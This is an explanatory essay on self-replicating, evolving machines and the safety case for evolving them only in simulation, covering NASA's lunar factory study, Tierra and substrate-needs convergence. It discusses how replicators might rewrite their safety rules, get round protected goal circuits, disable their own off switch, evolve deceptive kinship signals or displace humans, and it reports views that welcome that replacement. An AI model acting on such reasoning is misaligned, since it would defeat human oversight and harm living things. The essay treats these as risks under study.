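# Self-replicating, evolving machines: the risk of releasing them and the case for evolving them in simulation first

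## What self-replicating, evolving machines are

A self-replicating machine makes working copies of itself from materials or parts in its surroundings. If the copies vary and pass on their variations, and some variations help a machine survive and reproduce, the population will evolve by natural selection, much as animals and plants do. Programs with these properties have run on computers since the 1950s, but engineers have so far built only partial versions in hardware. Much of the research belongs to artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry to study or use them. Space engineers have also contributed, since a factory that could copy itself would be very useful on the Moon.

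The subject raises a safety question because physical copies take up room and use up matter and energy, and living things need all three.

### Copying, evolving and manufacturing

*Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), a history of the idea by the artificial-life researchers Taylor and Dorin, defines a self-reproducing machine as a machine or manufacturing plant that can collect and process raw materials and make a copy of itself "within a defined range of environments". Under this definition, the ability depends on the environment, so a machine that copies itself in a stocked laboratory may be unable to do so in a field.

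Self-replicating machines can be divided into three kinds. A standard-replicator makes faithful copies of itself and does nothing else of interest. An evo-replicator, or evolving replicator, makes copies that inherit variations affecting how well they survive and reproduce, so over many generations the population may acquire abilities its designers never gave it. A maker-replicator can manufacture other goods as well as copies of itself. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a NASA paper, proposed a lunar factory of this last kind, an automated plant under remote control that people could reprogram to make many products, including copies of the plant. The economic attraction is that the builders pay for one machine and send it somewhere inaccessible, where it makes the rest.

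People who work on evolving replicators differ from those who work on maker-replicators mostly in their attitude to change. The first group is trying to produce unexpected new behaviour, while the second wants a machine that does as its operators direct and treats evolution as a fault to design out. The two kinds are logically compatible, and the earliest serious theory, by the mathematician John von Neumann, described a machine that would both manufacture and evolve. In practice, according to the book's opening chapter, *Self-Reproducing Machines*, hardware projects have mostly pursued maker-replicators and software projects evolving ones. As a result, neither group has done much work on physical machines that evolve, the combination that causes most alarm.

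The vocabulary is not settled. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) reserves "self-replication" for identical copying and "self-reproduction" for copying with heritable variation. Taylor and Dorin use the words as synonyms because the literature contains several conflicting versions of the distinction. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Alex Ellery, an engineer who works on lunar replicators, and A. E. Eiben, a computer scientist who works on robot evolution, also use "self-replication" for both kinds of copying, though they know that others do not.

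### What evolution requires

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals reproduce, that offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), that offspring sometimes differ from their parents in ways they can pass on (variation), and that these differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. If any one of these is missing, adaptation stops. Machines that copied themselves perfectly would multiply without evolving, and a population in which every variant reproduced equally well would change only at random.

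Two terms from genetics help explain how a robot could meet these conditions. The genotype is the stored specification of a machine, and the phenotype is the physical machine built from it. *A Comparative Study of Brain Reproduction Methods for Morphologically Evolving Robots* (2023) gives an example. The phenotype of each robot body is a tree of modules, with bricks and motorised hinges branching out from one core. The genotype is a small mathematical network with four inputs and five outputs. The inputs are a module's three spatial coordinates and its distance from the core along the tree. The outputs determine what type of module goes there and how far to rotate it. The decoder always takes the most probable option, so decoding involves no randomness.

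Decoding involves no randomness, so the same network always produces the same body, which allows offspring to inherit their parents' traits. Variation comes from mutation, which alters the network, and crossover, which mixes the networks of two parents. Reproduction requires a way to build the body, and 3D printing can do this for modular bodies like these. Differences in success can arise in two ways. An experimenter can score the robots on a task and breed from the best. Alternatively, if robots found their own energy and parts and built their own young, those that found more would leave more copies without anyone scoring them. This second process is natural selection in the full sense, with no experimenter to change the goal or stop it.

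*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a theoretical study of self-reproducing patterns in grid-like computer worlds, distinguishes genotype from phenotype by disturbing a pattern and checking whether its offspring inherit the change. An inherited change was made to the genotype, or code, while any other change was made to the phenotype, the machine that does the work. For example, a robot with a bent leg will still build offspring with straight legs, but if the leg length in its stored specification is altered, its offspring will have the new length.

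This boundary need not apply to machines. A designer could let a parent copy everything it had learned in its lifetime into its offspring, which animals cannot do, according to standard evolutionary theory. *Machine Zygote* (2026) cites something close to this by Luo and colleagues (2023), who made a robot's learned controller settings inheritable by translating them back into its genotype. A population of machines that inherited learning this way could accumulate improvements faster than blind mutation would allow.

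### Evolving a controller and evolving a body

Much of evolutionary robotics carries none of the risks of a breeding population of robots. A robot consists of a body and a controller, the software that drives it. Researchers can evolve only the controller by loading candidate programs into the same robot one after another, keeping the better ones and varying them. The individuals in the evolving population are files. The process can run for a thousand generations on one robot, using only some electricity and wearing the motors.

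Evolving a robot's body, unlike evolving only its controller, requires building every new design that is to be tested physically. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) describes the crucial difference between evolving robots and ordinary evolutionary computing as the fact that the members of the population are objects in the real world. A newborn robot with a new shape may also have no program that suits it, a difficulty that controller evolution avoids. The experimenters therefore tested a method of learning to move on three physical robots, a "spider", a "gecko" and their offspring. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) compared two remedies in simulation. In one experiment, each offspring relied only on a controller mixed and mutated from those of its parents. In the other, each offspring started with an inherited controller and then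 improved it through learning.

Embodied artificial evolution is evolution in which the things that are born, selected and die are physical objects. A creature evolved in software and then built once as a demonstration does not qualify, because all the selection took place in the computer. Embodied evolution does not require self-replication. The spider and gecko robots did not build their offspring. People and their equipment can build every generation while the robots contribute only their genotypes, so the population evolves but cannot grow faster than its builders allow. Several of the safety proposals depend on keeping the ability to evolve separate from the ability to self-copy.

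### Dependence on surroundings, and closure

Taylor and Dorin warn that "no system is truly self-reproducing". Reproduction always results from a structure and an environment acting together. A virus can have a short genome because a cell does most of the work of reproducing it, and a printed page "reproduces" when a photocopier copies it. In their last chapter, *The Next Evolution*, they explain that a machine that controls more of its own reproduction, and leaves less to its environment, must be more complicated but could reproduce in a wider range of places.

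Closure measures where a machine stands on this scale. It is the degree to which a replicator can itself supply the parts, materials, energy and instructions that its copies need. *The Next Evolution* distinguishes two kinds of closure. A machine has production closure if it can make all of its own components, and material closure if it can gather all the raw materials from where it operates. A machine may have the first without the second, since it might be able to wind any motor it needs but have no source of copper.

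Closure is usually partial. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) gives the example of the first RepRap, a 3D printer meant to print its own parts, which could make half of its plastic components but none of its metal or electronic ones. For work in space, *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) describes a deliberate compromise of making the heavy structural pieces on site and shipping in the light "vitamin" components, such as computers, lasers and some chemical reagents. Closure also depends on quantity. Freitas, who took part in NASA's 1980 summer study of lunar factories, described a plant that would grow from a 100-ton "seed", and had to consider whether it could obtain enough of each material.

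A robot that makes 99 per cent of its own mass but cannot make its processor has high closure, yet it cannot reproduce once the supply of processors ends. This dependence is useful for safety, because whoever controls the supply of the missing component can stop the population from growing. A designer who works toward full closure, for sound economic reasons, is therefore also removing a safeguard.

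A group of machines may achieve closure even if no machine in it does so alone. No single machine tool can make another like itself, but a large enough collection of different machines might together make every machine in the collection. So a self-replicating system could exist even without a robot that builds robots.

### How fast the numbers grow

Suppose that each machine makes r copies in every generation, and that all the machines survive and go on copying. One machine then becomes 1 + r machines after the first generation, and the population multiplies by 1 + r each time after that. After m generations it stands at

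P = (1 + r)^m

With r = 1, the population doubles each generation, so one machine becomes two, then four, eight and sixteen. With r = 2, it triples each generation, and after 13 generations there are 3^13 = 1,594,323 machines.

Ellery and Eiben use these same values, two copies per generation for 13 generations, for the self-replicating machine they want to send to the Moon, and state a population of roughly two million. However, their printed formula adds up (1 + r)^i for every generation i from 1 to m, which gives 3 + 9 + 27 and so on up to 1,594,323, a total of 2,391,483. That sum counts machines more than once. After two generations nine machines exist, but the sum gives twelve, because it adds the three from the first generation again. If parents survive and keep copying, the right expression is (1 + r)^m alone, which gives 1,594,323. Both results round to two million, so the error doesn't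 affect their argument that a few generations turn one machine into an industry.

The total changes far more if each machine makes two copies once and then stops copying to do other work. After 13 generations there would be 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^13 = 16,383 machines, about a hundredth of the earlier figure. Neither calculation includes breakdowns, shortages or the time a generation takes. The formula describes early growth, before the machines run short of anything, and cannot be used to predict how long that period will last.

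### From Butler to von Neumann

The idea of machines that breed began as a joke about René Descartes's claim that animals are machines. In 1683 the French writer Fontenelle replied that a male and a female dog-machine left side by side will eventually produce a third, whereas two watches never will. By the 1830s some people took the possibility seriously. The German inventor John Adolphus Etzler planned a society without work, in which machines would make more machines from moulds. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) recounts that Etzler based his finances on a tenfold increase in their number every year. Etzler was writing before Darwin published his theory of evolution, and his machines were maker-replicators that did not evolve.

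In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued that people were creating their own successors. He reasoned that machines would treat people well, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines need people to feed them, mend them and deliver their young. This would last until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Scholars still disagree about how far Butler meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory.

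Nine years later, in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, Butler questioned whether machines needed such organs at all. He argued that clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, so the bumblebee is in that sense part of the clover's reproductive system, and people might already be part of the machines' reproductive system. This is an early version of the argument about group closure, and it makes the letter less reassuring.

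Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, described the mechanism more exactly. In a paper written around 1867 for a Cambridge discussion club, he imagined a machine that could learn and might make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their environment would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. The passage, quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Taylor and Dorin's chapter on the period, includes reproduction, inheritance, variation and unequal success. It had little influence because the paper was not published until 1994.

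In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", biochemical robots staff the factory that makes them but do not know the formula for their living material. The founder wrote it down, and the managers keep the manuscript in a safe. When the robots revolt and surround the building, the humans realise that the manuscript is their only bargaining chip, because without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, call this a struggle over the robots' DNA. It is also an early picture of control by withholding one essential input. The attempt fails because one of the managers' own party has burnt the manuscript by the time they go to fetch it.

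Von Neumann turned the speculation into a design in the late 1940s. He needed a definition of self-reproduction that excluded growing crystals, which reproduce in a naive sense. He therefore required "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" as well as the ability to make a similar organism, as quoted in Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*. He also faced a logical obstacle, because a machine that builds its copy from a complete internal description would seem to need that description to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

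The solution uses one tape in two ways. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the machine has a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit. The building unit reads the tape as instructions and builds what it describes. The copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate. If the tape describes the machine itself, the result is a second machine with its own tape. An error on the tape is heritable because it passes into both the offspring's body and the tape that the offspring will copy. Some errors could make the offspring more capable than its parent, and von Neumann regarded this growth in complexity as the point of the scheme.

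Von Neumann worked out the design in detail only for an abstract grid of squares, where one machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 cells, far more than the computers of the day could simulate. In that grid, the machine can create new parts wherever they are needed. The theory shows that self-replication with open-ended evolution is logically possible, but it doesn't account for fuel, raw materials, repair or waste. In 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli began evolving much simpler self-copying patterns of numbers on the computer at von Neumann's institute in Princeton.

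### The disagreement

Researchers now disagree about the questions von Neumann set aside. *The Next Evolution* warns that even very simple evolving replicators, loose in the physical world, might deprive the living ecosystem of matter, energy and space. On that view, we should expect them to compete with people and other organisms. Some researchers conclude that artificial evolution should stay inside computers, at least at first. Others would let robots evolve physically, provided that a single facility builds them all and people can shut it down. Ellery and Eiben want machines that copy themselves but do not evolve. Error-correcting codes would protect the machines' specification from change, and people could stop the copying by withholding materials the machines need. They doubt that anyone could fully control machines that learn and evolve, and argue that partial control is worse than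 none because it gives an illusion of control. Still others think the danger is remote because full closure is so far off and the physical obstacles are so large. Much of the disagreement is over two factual questions: whether replicators in the wild would outcompete living things, and whether a simulation can contain evolution and still provide reliable information about machines outside it.

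## The case that evolving machines would compete with living things

The argument is that evolving machines would compete with people, animals and plants even if nobody intended it and the machines were neither hostile nor clever. Among free-living machines, natural selection would favour the designs that left the most copies, whatever the designers had wanted. Building those copies would take space, energy and materials, some of which living things also need.

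### Selection favours whatever reproduces

Suppose engineers build a self-replicating machine to mine ore, and judge it by how much ore it delivers. Once the machines build their own offspring, the number of working copies each machine leaves, rather than the engineers' judgement, determines which designs become common, and a machine may leave more copies by mining less. Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which includes the report of a 1980 NASA study of a self-copying lunar factory, describes a hypothetical machine that begins to concentrate on reproducing and neglects its other tasks. Its offspring would have the same trait and might soon dominate the population.

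Some invented numbers illustrate how this would happen. Let one machine in a million carry a variant that multiplies 10 per cent faster per generation than the rest, perhaps because it spends less time mining. The ratio of variant machines to ordinary ones then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After n generations it is about 1.1^n / 1,000,000, which reaches 1 when

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 145

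After about 145 generations, the variant makes up half the population. For the first 96 generations its share is below 1 per cent, and an operator who inspected a few machines now and then could easily miss it. By generation 194 its share is above 99 per cent. With an advantage of only 1 per cent, the variant would take about 1,390 generations to reach half. Only the relative rates matter, so the result is the same whether the population is growing, steady or shrinking.

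The calculation assumes that copies inherit the variant, that it keeps its advantage, and that the first machine to carry it makes a copy before breaking down. Many useful variants would disappear by chance at that last stage, but a large population would keep producing new ones, and only one would have to survive long enough to be copied.

*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) considers artificial agents for which success means reproducing, rather than earning a score from an experimenter. Such an agent could abandon a sub-goal like moving fast whenever a different one helped it reproduce better. The paper predicts that populations of these agents would occasionally grow exponentially, like a plague, and at other times suffer waves of extinction. Their overall goal would be to reproduce fast, regardless of what people want.

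### From reproduction to competition

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world of evolving programs. In *Living Together* (1995), he calls evolution "an extremely selfish process", in which each species does what it can for its own survival. He thinks the potential for conflict with people is much higher for artificial life in hardware than for digital organisms, because the hardware would occupy the same physical space as people and might consume some of the same materials.

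Evolving machines and living things would need some of the same resources. A field of solar panels takes sunlight that plants would otherwise use, and a mine or factory takes land and often water. They would not compete for everything, such as protein and oxygen, which machines don't need as food, or copper ingots, which most living things don't use. But a growing population of machines would at some point reach the limits of the resources it had been using freely, and selection would then favour variants that could exploit others.

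Restraint would not evolve easily. If one machine stopped expanding to spare a meadow, its neighbour could expand into the meadow and leave more descendants. Natural selection produces cooperation between species, but generally where both sides gain by it, as clover and the bumblebee do, and it is unclear what a machine would gain from a meadow. Machines that still depended on people for parts would leave fewer copies if they harmed their suppliers, but that protection would weaken as machines made more of their own parts.

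Ray also gives a reason to treat this argument with caution. People share the planet with millions of freely evolving species that do not threaten to destroy us, although we threaten them. He describes living communities as networks of interdependence and points out that people already manage the evolution of cattle, rice, dogs and house plants. The selection argument establishes a conflict of interest, but not how severe it would be or who would win. Those are ecological questions, and the answers depend on how well machines could survive and reproduce outdoors.

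### Breeding and running wild

The comparison with domesticated cattle has become the main published objection to applying the selection argument to artificial intelligence. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that species which are selfish towards other species typically have an advantage over altruistic ones. AI agents that pursued their own interests with little regard for people might therefore be more likely to persist. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. When people choose which variants to keep, and favour docility and obedience, the process resembles the domestication of animals. They see no good reason to expect this to produce selfish machines, even in a fiercely competitive market.

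Eörs Szathmáry and fellow evolutionary biologists reopened the dispute in April 2026 with a warning in the journal *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", which their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes as AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they argue that AI and people already draw on the same energy, and that an efficiently self-replicating AI would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. Stuff, a technology magazine, reports that they consider this less likely if people keep breeder-like control, but think that an evolvable AI could always escape and go feral.

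Boudry rejects this picture of present-day AI but accepts the principle behind the case against physical replicators. In Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, one that works as well in silicon as in carbon. In an essay on HumanProgress, he advises against creating AI systems that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. A population of robots that find their own parts and build their own offspring would be such a case. The domestication argument is therefore reassuring only while people choose which machines reproduce.

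### Three risks of evolving robots

Things can go wrong even while people choose the parents. Eiben, the robot-evolution researcher, examined how with an ecologist, a legal scholar and a philosopher. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) call evolutionary robotics "second order engineering" because people design a system that evolves robots, instead of designing the robots, and so have less influence on the result. They trace the hazards to two features of evolution. It is wasteful, trying out a great many body forms for every one that succeeds, and some of those forms may be harmful. It is also unpredictable, because major changes often come from old features that acquire new functions.

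The hazard closest to the competition argument is that robots might evolve to reproduce quickly and could multiply until they used up the local supply of space, energy or raw materials, including air and water. The paper compares them to locusts, which are harmless alone but in a swarm can strip the crops from a vast area and leave people to starve.

Even a small population of robots can develop what the paper calls maladaptation, because selection for a task acts only on performance at that task. Robots selected for building might dismantle houses for the stones, and others might cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the most extreme cases, robots could injure people who got in their way. This partly answers the domestication argument, because people have set the goal here and the harm comes from what they left out of it. Cattle breeders can draw on thousands of years of experience with how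 cattle behave, but nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of robot.

Robots might also come to dominate people if they became superior to them intellectually, physically or "emotionally" (the paper's term for being stable and consistent). They might then arrange human life, perhaps benevolently, much as parents limit where a child may go and what it may do. People could lose some of their autonomy without being physically harmed. Domination could emerge as a by-product of the robots' abilities, even if selection did not favour it directly. It is the most speculative of the hazards and has the least to do with scarce resources.

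Eiben and colleagues argue that evolving robots could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, because they have bodies and can act on the world directly. Many people dismiss fears about superintelligent machines because they doubt that anyone will build one soon, but this risk doesn't depend on superintelligence. Ants and wasps are not individually clever, but their colonies do things that no single insect could, and robots might also be able to do more by cooperating in large numbers.

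This argument is partly convincing. Locusts, rats and rabbits have all done great damage without planning to, which suggests that a dangerous machine would need less intelligence than one might assume. But those animals also feed, repair and reproduce themselves using what they find in a field, which no robot can yet do. A dangerous machine would still need that degree of closure. Eiben and colleagues propose controls, chiefly a single centre where all reproduction takes place.

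### Warnings from the lunar factory study

The designers of NASA's lunar factory worried that they might be unable to keep it under control. They wrote that a machine that could reproduce and survive in largely unstructured surroundings "probably must also be capable of a certain amount of automatic or self-reprogramming". On the Moon, the machines would have to find their own materials, decide when to put resources into copying themselves, and repair one another. They would also need goals and some ability to solve problems, because nobody could list in advance everything that might disturb them.

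A machine that can alter its own program can also alter the safety rules people gave it. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume discusses the obvious defences and gives reasons to doubt each one. Engineers could fix the machine's goals in read-only hardware, but clever software can get round such restrictions in a large system, and a machine able to repair itself might be able to rewire itself. They could spread the protected circuits throughout the machine, hoping that it could not understand so much of itself at once, but this might not help. They could also omit the circuits from the machine's stored description of itself. But Richard Laing, who led the team, had already shown that a machine could in principle reproduce by inspecting its own structure, starting with almost no description.

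The machine's offspring could also inherit such changes, because the machine could use its own intelligence to update its stored specification. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, concludes that any capacity for change and evolution allows unforeseen and possibly catastrophic outcomes.

The NASA team went further than most later writers and asked what social behaviour might evolve. Suppose one machine acquires by chance the habit of repairing machines like itself and dismantling others. Its kind will increase at the expense of the rest, and after some generations every machine will favour its own kin, though nobody programmed it to. It would then be risky for a machine to let a stranger inspect it closely, so machines might come to rely on signals of kinship. A machine that gave a false signal could obtain repairs, materials and energy from non-relatives and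 so build more copies of itself. Selection would then favour machines that could detect the fraud. The team allowed that machines might also evolve to exchange favours with non-relatives, as some animals do, if they lived long, stayed in contact and depended on one another. But neither kind of cooperation would automatically extend to people.

The team thought a large factory would be comparatively easy to control, because a signal from Earth could cut its central power supply. Living things have no such supply, since they produce energy in every cell. The team was less confident about small replicators, of roughly 100 kilograms to 10 tonnes. Once many of these existed, people might find it almost physically impossible to stop them multiplying, and the team considered releasing predator machines to hunt them. It also listed four abilities a machine would need to find and disable its own off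 switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs and reconfiguring its own hardware. A machine that lacked any of them probably could not do it, but the team did not know whether having all four would be enough.

This part of the study is reasoning by engineers and scientists about a machine that nobody had built, and its essential claim includes the word "probably". The claim would fail if a fixed program, with human help by radio, could handle the variety of the lunar surface. Self-reprogramming is also not enough for evolution, because the altered program must be passed on to the copies and affect how many of them there are. Those who want machines that replicate without evolving hope to keep such changes out of the copies by protecting the specification. Even so, the team doubted that replicators belonged on Earth, despite its enthusiasm for them. *Realization*, the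 report's plan of work, says that social and ecological considerations make autonomous replicators less practical on Earth and "possibly even undesirable", whereas in space they would have room to multiply.

### Substrate-needs convergence

A recent argument goes further and concludes that a self-sufficient machine population would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if it began with good intentions towards people. Forrest Landry developed the argument, and Remmelt Ellen, programme coordinator of AI Safety Camp, which organises research projects on AI safety, has written several summaries of it. They call it substrate-needs convergence because it claims that machines would converge on meeting the needs of their substrate, the physical material they are made of.

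*The Control Problem* (2023), Ellen's longest statement of this argument, begins with maintenance. Every physical component wears out, so a machine population that no longer needed people would have to make its own spare parts. This would require running mines, chemical plants and chip factories, and maintaining the conditions each requires. The components would also change over time as the machines learned new code and combined parts in new ways. Some changes would happen to affect the surroundings in ways that helped more such components to exist. Those components would persist and spread, whether or not any person or the machines' own planning system had aimed at that result.

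Hardware and living things need different conditions. Chip production involves temperatures above 1,400 °C and computation runs best in extreme cold, both of which would kill people. Ellen infers that over time the machines would push conditions on Earth out of the range that organic life can survive. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a shorter version, he gives Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. He gives several reasons why the process would be so much faster than biological evolution. The machines could start with ready-made functions taken from human technology, copy code exactly between standard parts, and replace hardware in days or months, while people take decades to reproduce. They would also start on a planet much further from their ideal conditions, and so would have more reason to alter it.

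The argument holds that even a sufficiently intelligent system could fail to notice and correct all this. Any control system has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with its goals and then act. Each stage has limits, and errors compound from one stage to the next. Selection, by comparison, responds to every physical effect a component has, including those no sensor picks up. Ellen adds that a correction system would itself become a selective force, because it would remove the harmful variants it could detect and leave the undetectable ones to multiply.

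*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarizes the case in nine steps without taking a side. The fifth step is that preserving a system's original goals requires more control than is available to any system. Readers who discussed the summary, including Ellen, agreed that this step is the crux. Its writer argues only that it is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen did not provide one and said that the reasoning used an unfamiliar analytical language and took hours of conversation to convey.

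One critic of the fifth step doubted that small errors must build up until the whole system fails, since people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates and can put extra effort into backups. Another suspected that the argument held only over infinite time, or only for an incompetent superintelligence that neglected to monitor itself. The summary's author replied that the argument does not assume infinite time, and that the failure would come from a task that is impossible in principle, so allocating effort better could not fix it.

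A commenter on Ellen's shorter post gave the most detailed reply, arguing that deliberate engineering visibly works faster than selection. The commenter added that a machine could keep many copies of its software, have them constantly check one another, and shut down any that differed, so that even a single corrupted bit would take an enormous time to become established. A well-intentioned system could also move its industry to other planets or, if it found that nothing would work, put the world in better order and switch itself off. Ellen responded that checking for flipped bits is a simple problem, and that the method does not carry over to messy ones, such as the combined side effects of an automated industry. He said that people designed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but that a camera doesn't heal or clean itself. He also objected that the argument about a well-intentioned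 system assumed a machine could stay well-intentioned, which was the point in dispute.

The critics have the stronger argument about whether control is impossible. Control has limits, but nobody in these discussions showed that it must fall short of what is needed. The temperature example is also weaker than it looks, because a chip factory today keeps its furnaces above 1,400 °C with people living nearby. Ellen anticipates this objection and says that temperature is misleading because it is easy to control, whereas countless subtler conditions are not. His argument depends on those conditions, but he doesn't identify them.

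The disputed step hardly matters, however, for machines that people deliberately allow to evolve. That step argues that selection would defeat a superintelligent controller trying to resist it, and a population of simple evolving replicators would have no such controller. The remaining, more modest claim is that free-living machines would tend to alter their surroundings to suit themselves, as beavers and people do, and that their preferences would differ from ours.

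### Those who would welcome replacement

Some people expect machines to compete with living things and win, and are content with that. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, to whom we may reasonably hand over the future as parents do to their children. On this view, knowledge and culture are what deserve to survive, and machines could carry them better than human bodies do.

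The 1980 NASA team was attracted to a similar idea. It quoted Wesley's 1974 forecast that machines are a form of life that competes with the carbon-based kind and "will make carbon-based life extinct". The team thought this unduly pessimistic. People might dominate the machines, the machines might dominate people, or the two might live separately or in partnership. But the team also suggested that in the very long run humanity is either a biological "waystation" in the evolution of the universe or an evolutionary dead end, and that replicators sent into the cosmos would be our offspring in a real intellectual and material sense. It preferred partnership, in which humanity would gain a kind of immortality but become part of a larger system.

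In the 1990s, Ray reported that many people in the field of artificial life looked forward to "a beautiful future" in which artificial life replaced organic life and spread through the universe. Some hoped to escape death, and others wanted to turn nearly all the matter in the universe into living matter. They considered the change natural and inevitable, and cited two precedents. According to one theory of life's origin, the first genetic material was clay, which nucleic acids such as DNA later replaced. They said culture had since replaced genes as the main way humans evolve.

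The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta d'A. Belin are sometimes grouped with these writers because of their 1991 paper *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*. As *More Recent Developments* recounts, they expected artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve to emerge within 50 to 100 years. They also thought these organisms might speed up their evolution by deliberately rewriting their own genetic material. They believed the organisms could be either a disaster or a splendid achievement, and wanted people to begin influencing the outcome early.

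Ray rejected both precedents. He argued that the arrival of nucleic acids, whatever they replaced, was more the beginning of life than a handover from one form of life to another. Culture has also never replaced genetic evolution, which continues underneath it. Given the misery and destruction that human culture was causing, he did not trust it to design a successor to the rainforest. He thought organic life could spread into space with the help of intelligent machines that did not replicate, and he was satisfied with having a daughter as his form of immortality.

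Selection among free-living replicators would favour copying, and would preserve intelligence, curiosity or kindness only where these helped a machine to copy itself. This is a problem for those who welcome replacement, because they picture the successors as minds that would carry on what people value. If Eiben and colleagues are right that animal-level intelligence is enough to do serious harm, the machines that displaced us might be no more intelligent than animals and might preserve little of what people value.

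## The case for keeping artificial evolution inside computers

One response to the danger is to allow artificial evolution only where it doesn't take resources that people, animals or plants need. Programs that evolve inside a computer compete with each other for memory and processor time, and the owner can switch the computer off. Thomas Ray followed this plan when he built Tierra in 1990. He later argued that people should confine all freely evolving artificial things, at least until they understood them.

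### How Tierra works

A run of Tierra begins with one program in a block of memory called the "soup", which has room for 60,000 instructions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) likens memory to living space and processor time to energy. The first program, the "ancestor", is 80 instructions long and only copies itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a free block of that size. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and releases the copy as an independent program. The first copy takes 839 steps. Later ones take 813, because the parent has already measured itself.

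Each program gets a short turn on the processor before the next one runs. After about 400,000 steps, which took roughly two minutes on Ray's laptop, about 375 programs and their unfinished offspring fill 80 per cent of the memory. A part of the system called the "reaper" then starts deleting programs to make room. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper deletes whichever program is at the top. A program that makes errors moves up the queue, so old and faulty programs tend to be deleted first.

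The system creates variation by flipping random bits. It flips one somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also flips one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. Programs that leave more copies before the reaper removes them become common, without anyone scoring them.

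The best-known result is the evolution of parasites, which began with a single flipped bit. Programs in Tierra label their parts with short patterns of ones and zeros. To run a routine, a program gives the opposite pattern to the routine's label (0011 for 1100), and the system searches nearby memory for the nearest match. In the ancestor, 1100 labels the copying routine and 1110 labels the end of the program. If a mutation changes the copying routine's label to 1110, the program finds its "end" too early, calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring has no copying routine, but programs in Tierra can read and run their neighbours' code, though they can't overwrite it. When the offspring searches for a copying routine, the system finds one in a neighbour, and the offspring uses it to copy itself.

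Ray had written only the ancestor. Programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could exploit one of the resistant types. Next came "hyper-parasites", which took over the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. With the parasites gone, the hyper-parasites came to depend on one another to reproduce, and a new kind of cheat exploited that dependence. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine.

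In one experiment, Ray switched off mutation, expecting evolution to stop, but it continued. The parasites copied so sloppily that they moved pieces of code from one program to another, which produced enough variation for selection to work on. Disabling the mechanism he had built to supply variation was not enough to stop evolution, though he could still have turned off the computer.

### Why the programs cannot run elsewhere

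A processor can run only programs written in its own machine language, and Tierra's language belongs to a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as a simulation. The simulation software reads each Tierran instruction and works out what the virtual machine would do. On a computer without that software, nothing interprets the instructions, so a Tierran program is only data, as harmless as a text file. The literary scholar Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, gives the example of the label search. An ordinary computer would read a pattern such as 0110 as data and would not search for its mirror image.

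Ray had two other reasons for using a virtual machine. It could run on new computers as old ones became obsolete, and it could make evolution possible. Ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks the program, partly because there are so many possible instructions. Ray's example is the language of Core Wars, a game in which programs compete for control of a computer's memory. It has only about ten operations, but each comes with numbers attached, which makes about 10^11 distinct instructions. Tierra's language has 32 instructions and no attached numbers. Five bits can represent exactly 32 patterns, so a flipped bit always turns one valid instruction into another, which may be useless but will not crash the machine.

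The virtual machine's design therefore both confines the programs and allows them to evolve. Ray saw that this complicates the safety argument. If ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve, evolving programs could not take hold on ordinary computers, and the virtual machine protects against something that would not happen. In 1994 he thought ordinary machine code probably was too brittle, but said nobody had tested it.

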